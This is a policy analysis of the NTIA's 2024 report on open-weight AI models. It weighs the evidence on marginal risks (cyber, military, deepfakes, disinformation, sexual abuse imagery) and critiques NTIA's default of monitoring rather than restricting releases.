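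To judge the size of the effect, NTIA relied on a January 2024 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC expected finding and exploiting software flaws to depend on human expertise in the near term, so any limited uplift would be "restricted to existing threat actors that are already capable". It also considered the effects of AI uneven, and NTIA drew on this view in stating that the added risk varies with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. NTIA also drew on the NCSC in suggesting that the largest near-term gains from open weights might be in phishing and other ways of deceiving people.

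The assessment was a sensible source for a forecast about AI and cyber crime, but it was less useful for NTIA's question because the quoted passages don't separate open from closed models. In the same passages, the NCSC warned of a "realistic possibility" that shortages of expertise, equipment, time and money would matter less as more sophisticated models spread. That warning concerns future models, the only ones that a restriction on publishing weights could have affected.

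NTIA's other main argument was that open models continue an existing trend rather than transform it. For years, attack software has been getting easier for people with few resources to obtain. Metasploit, a toolkit for testing whether an attacker could break into a system, is available free online, as are some AI models that detect software flaws. Kapoor and colleagues had also suggested that hackers might not want to spend time and money adapting models to replace methods that work.

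This is a fair baseline for tasks that existing tools already do well. It is less convincing for people who can download Metasploit but don't know how to use it. Free tools provide the means of attack but little of the judgement about where and how to use them, and the NCSC assumed in its forecast that this judgement would remain scarce. A model that provided it would add something free tools don't, even if every technique were old. The argument from existing tools therefore holds only while models can't do much of an expert's work.

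NTIA concluded that it was "uncertain" how much an open model would meaningfully increase the risk. It added that the same abilities could help defenders, though many developers do their most effective defensive research internally. Under the heading "Further research", NTIA gives reasons for doubt but names no particular experiment. The obvious one would give attackers of similar skill an open model, a closed model or only existing tools, and compare what they achieved.

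The NCSC's forecast was explicitly about the near term, and later statements by developers make it hard to extend. In 2026 some developers reported that their closed models had reached the cyber thresholds in their own safety policies. These companies were assessing their own systems, often in controlled tests, and their reports don't establish how much harm criminals have done with open models. But the reports weaken the argument that open models add little risk because AI can't yet replace a skilled attacker. That argument needs checking again whenever closed models improve, since open ones may follow.

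### Military and intelligence use by "countries of concern"

The reasoning changes when the user is a rival state such as China, one of what American officials call "countries of concern". A rival government doesn't need a chatbot to find public information, but it could want American weights because they would save it the cost of training a model. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* says that many American open models were ahead of most closed models developed abroad. Foreign companies could download them and spend the savings on products, and foreign governments could spend theirs on talent or other technologies.

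NTIA saw open models as a way around American export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced computing chips to certain countries to slow their development of military AI. Training a large model requires many such chips, but the developer of an open model has already done the training. Engineers can also learn from a published model's architecture. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the agency that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models that performed about as well.

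Once a country has the weights, its armed forces can run the model on their own networks, including ones with poor connections, without the developer ever knowing. NTIA listed possible uses including target recognition, signal detection, combat simulation and drone swarms, citing a 2021 article on military AI that predates the current generation of open language models. It also wrote, without an endnote, that some foreign actors were already experimenting with such applications.

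Better evidence appeared in November 2024, a few months after the NTIA report, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Llama, an open-weight model, into a tool for military intelligence work. This was roughly what NTIA had feared. The episode doesn't settle the marginal risk, because it doesn't show whether the tool was useful or whether a Chinese model would have worked as well.

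To argue for closed models, OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. NTIA accepted that the closed release had helped, but also concluded from the case that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available.

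Both points are right, and they affect the marginal risk in opposite directions. Publishing weights adds less to hostile states' abilities if they can already get what they want from a closed model, but it removes a real protection if the provider can find those users and cut them off. The net effect depends on how often providers catch such users, which can't be worked out from OpenAI's account because it covers only the ones it caught.

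NTIA judged the added risk to military and intelligence research "unknown". It didn't know how much American open models contributed to foreign AI development, civil or military, or how countries chose between using those models and doing their own research, which it expected to vary by country. Laboratory experiments would help less here than with NTIA's other verdicts, because an answer would require information about foreign military programmes that ordinary researchers can't get and that the agency didn't claim to have.

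The baseline has since changed because China now has major suppliers of its own open models. The case for worrying about American weights was strongest when American open models were better than what rivals could build themselves. A Chinese military laboratory can now download a strong Chinese model, so it gains less from an American one of similar quality, and an American restriction would deny it less. Restrictions in 2023, when Llama 2 came out, might have mattered more, although the agency's evidence isn't good enough to show how much more.

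### Political deepfakes

A deepfake is a fabricated image, video or recording that makes somebody appear to say or do something they didn't. Open models make deepfakes cheaper to produce, and people can build simple apps on top of these models. NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being* warns that voters may believe the fakes, or may stop believing genuine recordings because they have heard about fakes. Researchers call the second effect the "liar's dividend" because it benefits politicians who want to deny something real.

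NTIA wrote that the capacity to make convincing deepfakes with open models "has introduced marginal risk to the integrity of democratic processes", citing a comment from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. At the end of the passage, it wrote that current open dual-use models "may not substantially exacerbate" the creation of deepfakes or do major damage to society, because people can already make deepfakes with closed models.

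The statements are compatible if the added risk is real but small. They also refer to different models. The second is about dual-use foundation models, which are large by definition. NTIA noted that most open models capable of political deepfakes had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so small open models might have created a danger to which large ones added little. But in that case the first statement would be wrong by NTIA's own definition, which counts only the additional risk from large models as marginal.

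Its examples don't isolate the effect of open weights either. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a fake President Biden, voiced by a closed model, discouraged them from voting in the primary. Campaigners in India, including supporters of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, used open models to make videos that addressed voters by name. Some accounts after the election suggested that the feared confusion hadn't occurred and that politicians had found it easier to communicate in the country's 22 official languages. The third example, a 2022 video in which a fake President Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms, includes no information about the model used to make it.

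The milder verdict rests mainly on the comparison with closed models, and the New Hampshire calls are good evidence that a closed model can be enough to make a harmful fake. But one failure isn't enough to estimate how many fakes closed providers refuse to make. NTIA said it was hard to estimate these risks precisely, particularly the difference between open and other models, because image and video generators were new and people report the harms unreliably. It expected the danger from deepfakes to grow as open models improved.

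### Disinformation

Open models may let more people produce disinformation (false material spread on purpose), and may help foreign governments write it to suit the audience's culture and language. NTIA quoted disinformation researchers who expected generative models to improve the content of campaigns, reduce their cost and increase their scale. Most of these predictions apply to closed models too, and open weights mainly add access for people whom a closed provider would refuse or ban.

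NTIA wrote that there was "evidence" of people already using open models to create such content. The endnote cites a comment by the digital-rights organisation Access Now. The quoted passage describes what malicious people can do with open models and how they could "potentially misuse them". This supports a claim that such use is possible, so NTIA's sentence is more definite than the evidence it cites, as with endnote 49.

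However, NTIA cited researchers who thought the cost of writing false stories had never been the main obstacle to disinformation. A campaign also has to get past social media platforms and other distributors to reach people. Two authors at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, added that disinformation is much older than AI and that generative tools may help those who fight it. The agency therefore described opinion as "mixed" on whether open models pose a distinct risk at current capability levels.

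The disagreement is about whether the volume of false material matters by itself. If platforms can filter ten times as much of it as easily as they filter it now, the increase changes little. If the extra material overwhelms them, the same models could do serious harm even if their writing is no more persuasive than a person's. NTIA identified this as the key question and noted that some researchers doubted that volume would have such an effect, but it had no measurement of how much the platforms could filter.

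The NTIA also wanted research on people getting false information directly from a chatbot rather than through a social media platform. Little work existed on whether people believe a chatbot more readily than a social media post. The agency was concerned with unintentional model errors as well as deliberate deception, and mentioned lawyers who had submitted court papers citing legal sources that ChatGPT had invented. Those cases are evidence that people trust such systems too much, but they don't measure the added risk of open weights because ChatGPT is a closed service.

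## Sexual abuse imagery, the added risk the report did find

NTIA was far more definite about the added risk from sexual imagery than from weapons, hacking or disinformation. People were already using open models to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and nonconsensual intimate images of adults. NTIA concluded that the volume and speed of production made this an added risk "over both existing closed foundation models and existing technologies". It expected the threat to grow as open models improved, but did not recommend restricting the models used to make these images.

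### The evidence behind the finding

For weapons and cyber attacks, NTIA mostly had to reason about what models might let people do, but for sexual abuse imagery it had reports of victims. Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, told the agency that offenders were using open models to sexualise innocent pictures of children and extort the children, and that children were bullying classmates with such images.

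NTIA also relied on two 2023 reports from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services. It cited one for an increase in AI-made CSAM and the other for the discovery that the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, had included known abuse material. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed, reported on how offenders were using AI. NTIA cited that report when it wrote that people could easily mistake the AI-made images for photographs and that some depicted real children.

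These sources overlap somewhat, because Rebecca Portnoff, an author of the first Stanford report, is Thorn's head of data science. But the evidence has met a stricter standard than most of what NTIA cited elsewhere. That Stanford report was the only one of the seven misuse studies Kapoor and colleagues reviewed that completed every step of their procedure.

The added risk compared with older technologies is fairly clear. Before generative AI, synthetic CSAM was mostly unrealistic, such as anime-style drawings, and a convincing fake of an adult took photo-editing skill and a lot of time. Open models removed much of the need for that skill and time. NTIA added that the victims are disproportionately women and teenagers, and that many people shown in fake intimate images have never shared a nude picture.

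The comparison with closed models has less evidence behind it. NTIA argued that a closed provider can more easily block requests, which is true, but providers don't always succeed. The fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread online in early 2024 came from a closed model. The web edition of the chapter also states that open models generate most such content, which would be the most useful fact in the comparison, but it has no endnote. The endnote to the main finding cites only Kapoor and colleagues' discussion of intimate images, so it doesn't directly support the part about children.

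NTIA also wrote that the legal system isn't equipped to handle the influx. It cited a 2019 *New York Times* article, which reported that technology companies had found over 45 million photos and videos of child abuse in the previous year. The article shows that investigators were already overloaded, which makes a further increase more harmful, but it is older than the image models in question and so can't show how they affected police work.

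### Why it led to no restriction

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the 10 billion that NTIA took as the minimum for a dual-use foundation model. NTIA acknowledged that its chapter on societal risks "extrapolates" from models too small to fall within the report's scope, and that no open text-to-image model exceeded 10 billion parameters at the time.

The finding therefore depends on which definition of marginal risk one uses. Abusive imagery counts as a marginal risk under the definition from Kapoor and colleagues, which opens the chapter, but it fails the second of NTIA's own conditions, which excludes any risk that smaller models pose equally. NTIA used both definitions and didn't reconcile them.

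NTIA also used this imagery as an argument against restrictions. In *Policy Approaches*, the chapter that compares the government's options, the agency warned that poorly scoped restrictions might miss important risks, such as CSAM and non-consensual imagery, which people make with models well below the size threshold.

This is a sound objection to a size-based law. But the threshold came from Biden's order, as NTIA interpreted it, and a legislature could write a law that covers image generators of any size. The example shows that the order's definition doesn't fit this harm, but it gives no reason to think that a better-fitting rule would fail.

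NTIA had limited room to do more because Biden had asked only about dual-use foundation models, and an image generator might not meet his condition about dangerous tasks even if it were large enough. Still, the agency had made an exception for small biological design tools, and it could have said just as plainly that small image models needed their own policy. It did advise the government to consider ten factors in future definitions, including the kind of information a model processes and its known harmful uses. Those factors would allow a later definition to include image models, but NTIA didn't propose including them.

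The observation about size also soon went out of date. On 1 August 2024, two days after NTIA published its report, the German company Black Forest Labs released an open image model with 12 billion parameters. That model meets the size condition, though NTIA would still have to compare it with the smaller ones.

A better reason for hesitation, whatever the order's wording, is that no rule about publication can recall the image models already in circulation. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for models that do something new, such as making realistic video.

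Finding an added risk also does not settle whether it outweighs the benefits, which for image models include cheap tools for artists and small businesses. NTIA declined to weigh the two, either overall or within individual chapters. In its summary, it left its firmest finding of harm as an open question, asking how to weigh the other considerations "against the introduction and dissemination of CSAM/NCII content" (NCII is non-consensual intimate imagery).

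### Acting on the images or on the models

In a comment to NTIA published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), 21 researchers, including Kapoor and Bommasani, wrote that the most severe and likely marginal risks of open models appeared to be CSAM and non-consensual imagery. They thought other risks had received "disproportionate policy attention with little substantiated evidence". Yet they doubted that controlling the weights was the answer, and suggested that the best places to intervene might be downstream, after somebody has the model.

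Downstream measures apply whatever model the offender used. A law against publishing an intimate image without consent covers the Taylor Swift pictures as well as images from open models, including models people downloaded years ago. Requiring platforms to remove such images limits how many people see them, and NTIA thought the harm depended partly on distribution. These measures also don't restrict the many people who use image generators lawfully.

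NTIA based its finding on the fear that producers would flood platforms with more material than moderators and police could process, but downstream measures leave the extra work to those same people. Detection also works best on images that analysts have already identified, while a generator keeps producing new ones. Some of the harm never reaches a public platform. A rule about removing posts does little for a child whom somebody threatens privately with a fake picture, though criminal law can still apply to the person making the threat.

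Those who want to act earlier can point to decisions that only developers make, such as checking training data for abuse material before release. That is a reasonable demand after the discovery about Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a submission to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, Portnoff described a working group that Thorn had organised with All Tech Is Human, another non-profit, where representatives of leading generative AI companies were working on "Safety by Design" measures against the sexual abuse of children. Such measures are voluntary, and users can undo some safeguards once they have the weights, so the measures probably do more to make abuse harder than to prevent it.

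Sites that host models are another place to act. Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of image models that run on a phone or laptop, but they considered a crackdown on versions tailored to non-consensual imagery feasible and warranted. This distinction seems right. Banning a general image model would block many lawful uses for little protection. A model adapted specifically to make abuse material has no lawful uses, and removing it from the main hosting sites would at least put off casual offenders.

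Britain has put something close to this into criminal law. According to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), which drew on reporting by *The Guardian*, the government has made it illegal to adapt an AI model to create CSAM or to distribute such a model. Developing one carries up to five years in prison. The offence depends on the model's purpose, so it needs no parameter threshold. It also doesn't require an assessment of how much risk a release adds, since lawmakers treated such models as unacceptable in themselves.

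The IWF wants more than that. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a poll in which 82% of British adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. The poll is evidence of public support for acting on the systems themselves, but it doesn't settle the technical question of whether such a requirement could work for weights that people run at home.

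### Laws since the report

The US Congress chose the downstream approach. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Donald Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, explicitly including realistic AI forgeries. Platforms that host users' posts had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

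The Act places no obligations on people who develop or publish models. It does not make creating a fake of an adult a crime unless the creator publishes it or threatens to, and its removal process starts only when a victim finds the image and asks. But civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worried that the deadline would push platforms to delete lawful material without checking the complaint. The Act changed less for child abuse imagery, because federal law already covered computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs of real children.

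Amendments to the European Union's AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and ban AI-generated intimate imagery and CSAM from 2 December, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act regulates those who supply and use AI systems, and its exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to practices it prohibits. Its effect on open weights is harder to predict because it treats a model as a component of a system, not a system in itself. A company that sells an app for making such images is therefore a much clearer target than somebody who only publishes the weights.

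The bans also differ from what child-protection groups had asked for. IWF's March statement, *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), called on EU legislators to criminalise all forms of AI-generated CSAM in separate laws that they were still negotiating. Regulators enforce the AI Act mainly by fining suppliers and users, which does not replace a criminal offence of possessing the material.

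### What the IWF has counted

The IWF's figures have risen sharply since NTIA wrote, though not steadily.

| Period | What IWF analysts found |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 13 AI videos |
| 2025 | 8,029 AI images and videos, 14% more than in 2024; 3,440 of them videos |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 AI still images, against just over 4,500 in all of 2025 |

The 2025 total comes from the IWF's March statement, and the video figures come from the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). The 2026 comparison comes from a later IWF statement (2026), with the counts reported in the Free Press Journal. The newspaper also reported that Report Remove, a British service that helps children block intimate images of themselves, had already received 420 reports of faked or manipulated pictures in 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

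The IWF counts what its analysts find and judge to be criminal, so its totals depend partly on where they look. None of these figures separates images made with open models from those made with closed ones, so they can't show how much of the increase is due to open weights.

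## From insufficient evidence to no restrictions

When NTIA considered policy, it had one firm finding of added risk and a longer list of uncertain ones. The evidence wasn't enough to determine what the government should do, but the President still needed advice. The agency compared three policies and recommended the middle one.

### The three options

The strictest option was to restrict the weights of certain classes of dual-use foundation models. NTIA said the government could ban publication, control exports, or license the companies that receive weights. It could also require developers to release models in stages, or have an agency approve a model's licence before the weights come out.

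Restrictions could make it harder for malicious people to adapt models, particularly those with biological training data, and for rival states to build on American work. But NTIA argued that outsiders would learn less about advanced models, that research on safety and bias would slow, and that investment and talent might move to more permissive countries. Rivals could then gain, and the United States and its allies would have less say over which models reach the public. NTIA conceded that these drawbacks depend on the kind of restriction and might be smaller for targeted ones. Its objections are therefore much weaker against a rule for, say, a handful of biological models than against a broad ban.

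Under the second option, the government would keep evaluating models for signs of unacceptable risk and build the capacity to respond. Officials would have time to hire staff and learn about the technology, they could aim their measures at specific dangers, and the public would keep the benefits of open models in the meantime. But monitoring would be expensive, because AI affects so many parts of government. Reporting duties could heavily burden small companies, and compulsory disclosure could expose trade secrets. If officials monitored badly, they would spend a lot of money without reducing the risks much. Rival states could also keep using American models.

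The third option was to leave open models alone or promote them through subsidies, government purchasing or favourable regulation. This would put the least burden on developers and help small businesses and academic researchers, who usually share their resources and have lost ground to private companies. But NTIA thought that it would leave the government less able to understand new risks or prepare for them, and that promoting openness might make those risks worse. If a model created new biological or cyber threats, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use it.

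The agency's recommendation combined parts of all three. It chose monitoring and left restriction as a later option. In NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the web summary of these chapters, the advice against restricting weights applies only "at this time". NTIA also wanted the government to support openness, and it suggested subsidies for open models. Uncertainty made it unwilling to restrict open models but not to subsidise them, even though a subsidised release is as permanent as any other.

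### The benefits it counted

Much of NTIA's report covers the benefits of open weights, including safety research. Universities, non-profits and individuals who can't afford to train a large model can experiment on one that somebody else has published. Researchers have used Llama 2, for example, to study how developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. Kapoor and colleagues explained that access through an API is often a poor substitute for open weights. Companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents other researchers from repeating experiments, and their safety filters block some legitimate work, such as a 2022 study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech.

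Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims about its model. NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing but insufficient for a thorough audit. Researchers may also need the training data, for instance to find out whether a model amplifies biases in that data, but developers of open models often don't publish it.

Competition in AI favours a few large companies because training an advanced model is very expensive and copying it is cheap. NTIA contrasted the $2.6 billion that officials had requested over six years for a national AI research resource with the more than $7 billion that Meta expected to spend on AI processors in 2024 alone. It doubted that open weights would change who trains the most advanced models, but expected them to help start-ups, which could build products without paying a large developer that might cut off their access. Products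 based on a wider variety of models are also less likely to fail in the same way at the same time. Kapoor and colleagues compared the danger of such shared failures to Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that affected a vast number of computers because so many used the same makes of processor.

However, the agency warned that open weights could give a false impression of competition while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. In 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described the effect of open weights on competition as a key evidence gap and said it was unclear whether the effect would be positive or negative.

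A company that runs a model on its own machines can search its confidential records for signs of an attack without sending them to anyone else. NTIA mentioned SecurityBERT, a threat-detection model that its developers adapted from an open one. Defenders who want to rehearse against realistic attacks also need models as good as the attackers'.

The last major benefit was American influence. If foreign companies build on American open models, they may have less reason to develop their own, and the United States may have more say in international norms. NTIA named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as partners that supported open models, and hoped that developing countries with access to American models would rely less on those of "countries of concern". It added that products based on American weights wouldn't necessarily uphold democratic values. The same downloads could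 also help a rival's armed forces.

These benefits are plausible, and some are well documented. But NTIA mostly described what open weights do in general, while its own test was about what future releases would add to the models people already have. Researchers could keep studying Llama 2 under any new rule, but they would lose the chance to study newer models, which could be a serious loss if findings about old models don't carry over. The agency didn't estimate that loss or most of the risks.

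### The argument step by step

NTIA didn't number the steps of its argument, but they can be set out like this:

1. The government should adopt rules aimed at open weights only if their added risks outweigh their added benefits.
2. The evidence is insufficient to show that they do, or that they never will.
3. Restrictions now would be costly and would limit the gathering of evidence.
4. If evidence of danger appears, the government can still restrict models that developers haven't yet released.
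5. The government should therefore monitor open models and not restrict them now.

The conclusion also assumes, though NTIA did not say so, that the models developers release during the monitoring will do no more harm than the restrictions would have. If one of those models turned out to be catastrophic, the power to restrict the next one would do little to repair the damage.

Comparing risks with benefits is a sensible basis for rules that single out open models, but NTIA did not say how far the risks must exceed the benefits. It wrote in one place that risks should "sufficiently" outweigh benefits and in another that they should do so "substantially". It also said that restrictions on access should require "significant evidence of risk". Under the "substantially" standard, the government would not restrict a model that did slightly more harm than good. That may be reasonable, since rules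 have drawbacks too. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends that companies or regulators settle on a stable level of tolerable risk before they analyse marginal risk. Without one, each set of officials can interpret "substantially" as it likes.

NTIA found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions are appropriate now or that they will never be appropriate. These two claims aren't opposites, so the statement is less even-handed than it sounds. Admitting that the evidence doesn't prove the second claim concedes very little, because nobody could prove it for every future model. The opposite of the first claim is that restrictions are not appropriate now, and NTIA did not claim to have sufficient evidence for that either. It nevertheless advised the government not to restrict open model weights now.

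### The default

Deciding without sufficient evidence requires a default for when neither side can prove its case. NTIA's default was to let developers publish model weights. Those who want restrictions have to show that a class of models is dangerous enough to justify them, and developers don't have to show that their models are safe.

The agency gave reasons for defaulting to no restrictions in several places, though it did not present them as a defence of a default. In its summary, it said its advice followed "longstanding" American policies favouring wide access to digital technology. It also noted that the government had tended towards a laissez-faire approach to new technologies, citing a 1997 Clinton administration document that favoured self-regulation of the Internet. Finally, it pointed to the "substantial burdens" that restrictions would impose on builders and users of open models.

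Tradition is the weaker reason. It explains why an American agency would start from openness, but the policy developed around technologies whose harms were easier to correct. NTIA observed that early enthusiasts for the World Wide Web hadn't foreseen that connecting people could also make them lonely. The burden on developers and users is a better reason because it concerns the effects of restrictions. But it covers only the burden of restricting a harmless model, and a default also has to account for the harm a dangerous model could do without restrictions.

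As an invented example, suppose that releasing a model would bring a benefit of 10 and would cause a harm of 100 with probability *p*. The expected net benefit is 10 − 100*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 10%.

Suppose the best available evidence shows only that *p* is between 2% and 30%. The default then determines whether the developer publishes the model. Under NTIA's default, the developer publishes it, because nobody has shown that *p* is above 10%. If the default were to withhold, the developer would have to keep the model back on the same evidence, because nobody has shown that *p* is below 10%.

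The two mistakes aren't equally harmful, however. If *p* is really 2%, withholding the model loses a net benefit of 8. If *p* is really 30%, releasing it causes a net loss of 20, so with these numbers wrongly withholding does less harm. If the evidence instead put *p* between 1% and 12%, wrongly withholding the model could lose as much as 9, while wrongly releasing it could lose no more than 2, and openness would be the better default. NTIA applied one default to all models, but a good default depends on how bad the plausible worst case is, which probably differs between a better writing assistant and a model that designs viruses.

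Officials could make a best guess instead of relying on a default. If they thought every value of *p* from 2% to 30% was equally likely, their average would be 16%, and the release would be worth −6. NTIA had some reason not to guess, since a made-up probability can make weak evidence look more precise than it is. But anyone who allows the release is still acting as if *p* were below 10%.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for a different default from NTIA's. It recommends thorough testing and independent evaluation before the release of any model that may be able to help create weapons of mass destruction, and rejects "a precommitment to release open-weight models, regardless of the risks". NTIA made no such commitment, and it wanted the government to define which models should be tested before release. The two differ most over inconclusive tests, after which NTIA's default would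 still let the developer publish the weights.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argued more generally that high standards of proof can lead governments to neglect some risks systematically. They also argued that calls for more evidence had delayed regulation and protected industry in past debates over tobacco and fossil fuels. They thought regulation should first help people find and study the risks, which is very close to what NTIA recommended. Their objection applies to the period while evidence is being gathered, because allowing publication by default lets risks that are hard to measure go unaddressed, however large they are.

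### Releases that nobody can undo

The case for caution is stronger when a decision is permanent. *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating* (2019), an economics paper, summarises the standard result that waiting has value when an investment is irreversible and its worth is uncertain. Investors may learn something that changes their minds, and they can still go ahead later.

Extending the example shows this. Suppose that *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 15%. The average is 8%, so releasing the model now is worth 2. But suppose that a year of testing would reveal which figure is right, and that the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 8.

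| Decision | Value if *p* is 1% | Value if *p* is 15% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9 | −5 | 2 |
| Test for a year, then release only if *p* is 1% | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |

Delaying the release is better, even though an immediate release would be worthwhile on average. NTIA recommended waiting before restricting, but a restriction can be reversed and a release can't, so the result seems to favour holding back the release while the evidence comes in.

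The best reply is that waiting helps only if people learn something. If the year of testing failed to settle the question, the developer would be left with a benefit of 8 and an average harm of 8, so a release would be worth nothing. Waiting would therefore be better than releasing now only if the tests had more than about a 57% chance of success. The 2019 economics paper, which models a company that learns from a pilot project before expanding or closing it, similarly finds that the value of waiting falls as the information becomes noisier, because the company learns more slowly. When NTIA claims that a ban would limit the gathering of evidence, it is in effect claiming that waiting would teach people little.

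Restrictions can also do lasting damage. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, noted that experts had warned against both too much access and too little, and thought either mistake could be hard to reverse. If today's models are fairly safe and later ones won't be, the present may be a critical time for safety research, and restrictions could waste it. If a ban drove researchers and investors abroad, they might not return when the government lifted it.

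The government also faces a series of releases and can block further ones at any point. This helps if danger grows gradually and officials notice in time. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a similar problem in climate policy, where emissions are largely irreversible and scientists learn only over time how harmful they are. In its stylised model, waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be near.

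For open weights, this means monitoring without restrictions is a good policy if officials learn faster than open models become dangerous. The record since 2024 isn't encouraging. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk compared with closed models as unclear, and Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives. Meanwhile, open models have stayed close behind the leading closed ones.

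### Evidence that may come too late

NTIA also acknowledged that most research concerns models that developers have already released. Such research provides a baseline but can't directly measure the risk of the next model. The agency warned that unless research and monitoring improved, evidence that would justify restrictions might arise only after the dangerous models had appeared. Its executive summary refers to models "developed or released", while the background chapter refers only to models "released". The difference matters because officials who learn of a danger after a model is trained can still prevent its release, but once the weights are public they can only deal with the consequences.

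The agency answered by treating closed models as leading indicators, or early warnings of what open models will be able to do months or years later. If a closed model proves dangerous, the government has some time to act before an open one catches up. This is a good answer for general-purpose language models, because the companies with the most computing power have usually kept their best models closed.

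It works less well for biological design tools. An endnote in NTIA's report quotes a comment from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, that academic laboratories develop most of these tools and that most are open. So there may be no closed predecessor to test, and a dangerous tool could be public before anyone outside the laboratory had examined it. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that users can improve a model after its release well beyond what early tests showed.

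### Whether gathering evidence requires full release

The argument depends most on the claim that restrictions would limit the evidence. Without that claim, waiting before release looks better than waiting to restrict. NTIA considered this limit on evidence a disadvantage of prohibiting even some releases. But its report also describes ways to study a model without publishing it, called structured access, in which selected people get specific kinds of access. For example, a developer could give the weights to vetted researchers or let outsiders fine-tune the model through an API.

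Structured access may be enough to gather evidence about what a model can do, and developers can gather some of that evidence themselves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and other open models did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risk, but it released the model anyway. It had made these comparisons with closed and open models while it could still have withheld the weights.

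Evidence about what people do with a model is harder to get in advance. NTIA noted that technical tests can't anticipate all the ways people will use a model "when set loose in society". This is its best argument that full release is informative. But full release may well produce more research and less knowledge about criminal use, because downloaded models are hard to monitor. Kembery and colleagues argued that public release can for this reason reduce decision-makers' understanding of who is using a model and how.

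Under structured access, a developer that chooses the researchers can exclude critics, and an audit that needs the company's permission isn't fully independent. The Georgetown group's comment also noted that many academic researchers don't have the time or money to run an API, so a rule against open weights could stop them from sharing their tools. Kembery and colleagues thought evidence about the risks and benefits of different kinds of access was generally lacking, so nobody had shown that structured access could replace publication.

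NTIA did recommend that the government retain the ability to offer researchers structured access in situations that could pose a risk but where "there is not enough information". That description fits the agency's account of open weights in general. But NTIA didn't explain why structured access should be kept for later instead of becoming the interim policy for the most worrying models, such as those with specialised biological data. This is the largest gap in its case, since such a policy would leave most open models unrestricted and still produce much of the evidence NTIA wanted.

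### Whether the government could still restrict later

The argument also depends on the government being able to act when the evidence arrives. NTIA admitted that it did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and made building that capacity a large part of its recommendation. It suggested that existing export law might support restrictions but didn't examine the legal authority in detail. Two years later, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* noted that government bodies, including NTIA and the UK's AI Security Institute, had recognised restriction as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism existed for imposing it. In their comment to NTIA, the biosecurity specialists at Johns Hopkins had asked the government to prepare export controls on open models in advance so that it could use them when necessary,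 though they didn't want them imposed in 2024.

A government that restricts American models can't stop foreign developers from publishing theirs, and NTIA treated this as an argument against restrictions. Suppose that in the first example, 4 of the 10 points of benefit exist only because the model is American, such as influence abroad, and that there is a 50% chance that a foreign company will soon publish an equally capable model anyway. A restriction then loses those 4 points plus half of the other 6, or 7 in total. It prevents only half of the harm, or 50 × *p*, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 14%, instead of 10%. If the foreign release is certain, the restriction loses 4 points of benefit and prevents no harm.

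This is a sound reason to demand stronger evidence before restricting, though it was weaker in 2024, when American open models had more of a lead over foreign ones. It also undermines the plan to restrict later, because as foreign developers improve, the longer the government spends monitoring, the less an American restriction would prevent. The agency replied that restrictions depend heavily on international agreement, and it urged the government to make cooperation on open weights a priority. A restriction might also give defenders some months to prepare, which could be valuable if they used the time well.

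Some commenters also told NTIA that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech, because some courts have extended such protection to open-source software. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that weights communicate information to a computer, as software does. NTIA also cited a 2024 article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. The agency left the question to the courts, but suggested that a restriction based on something other than expression, such as a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges.

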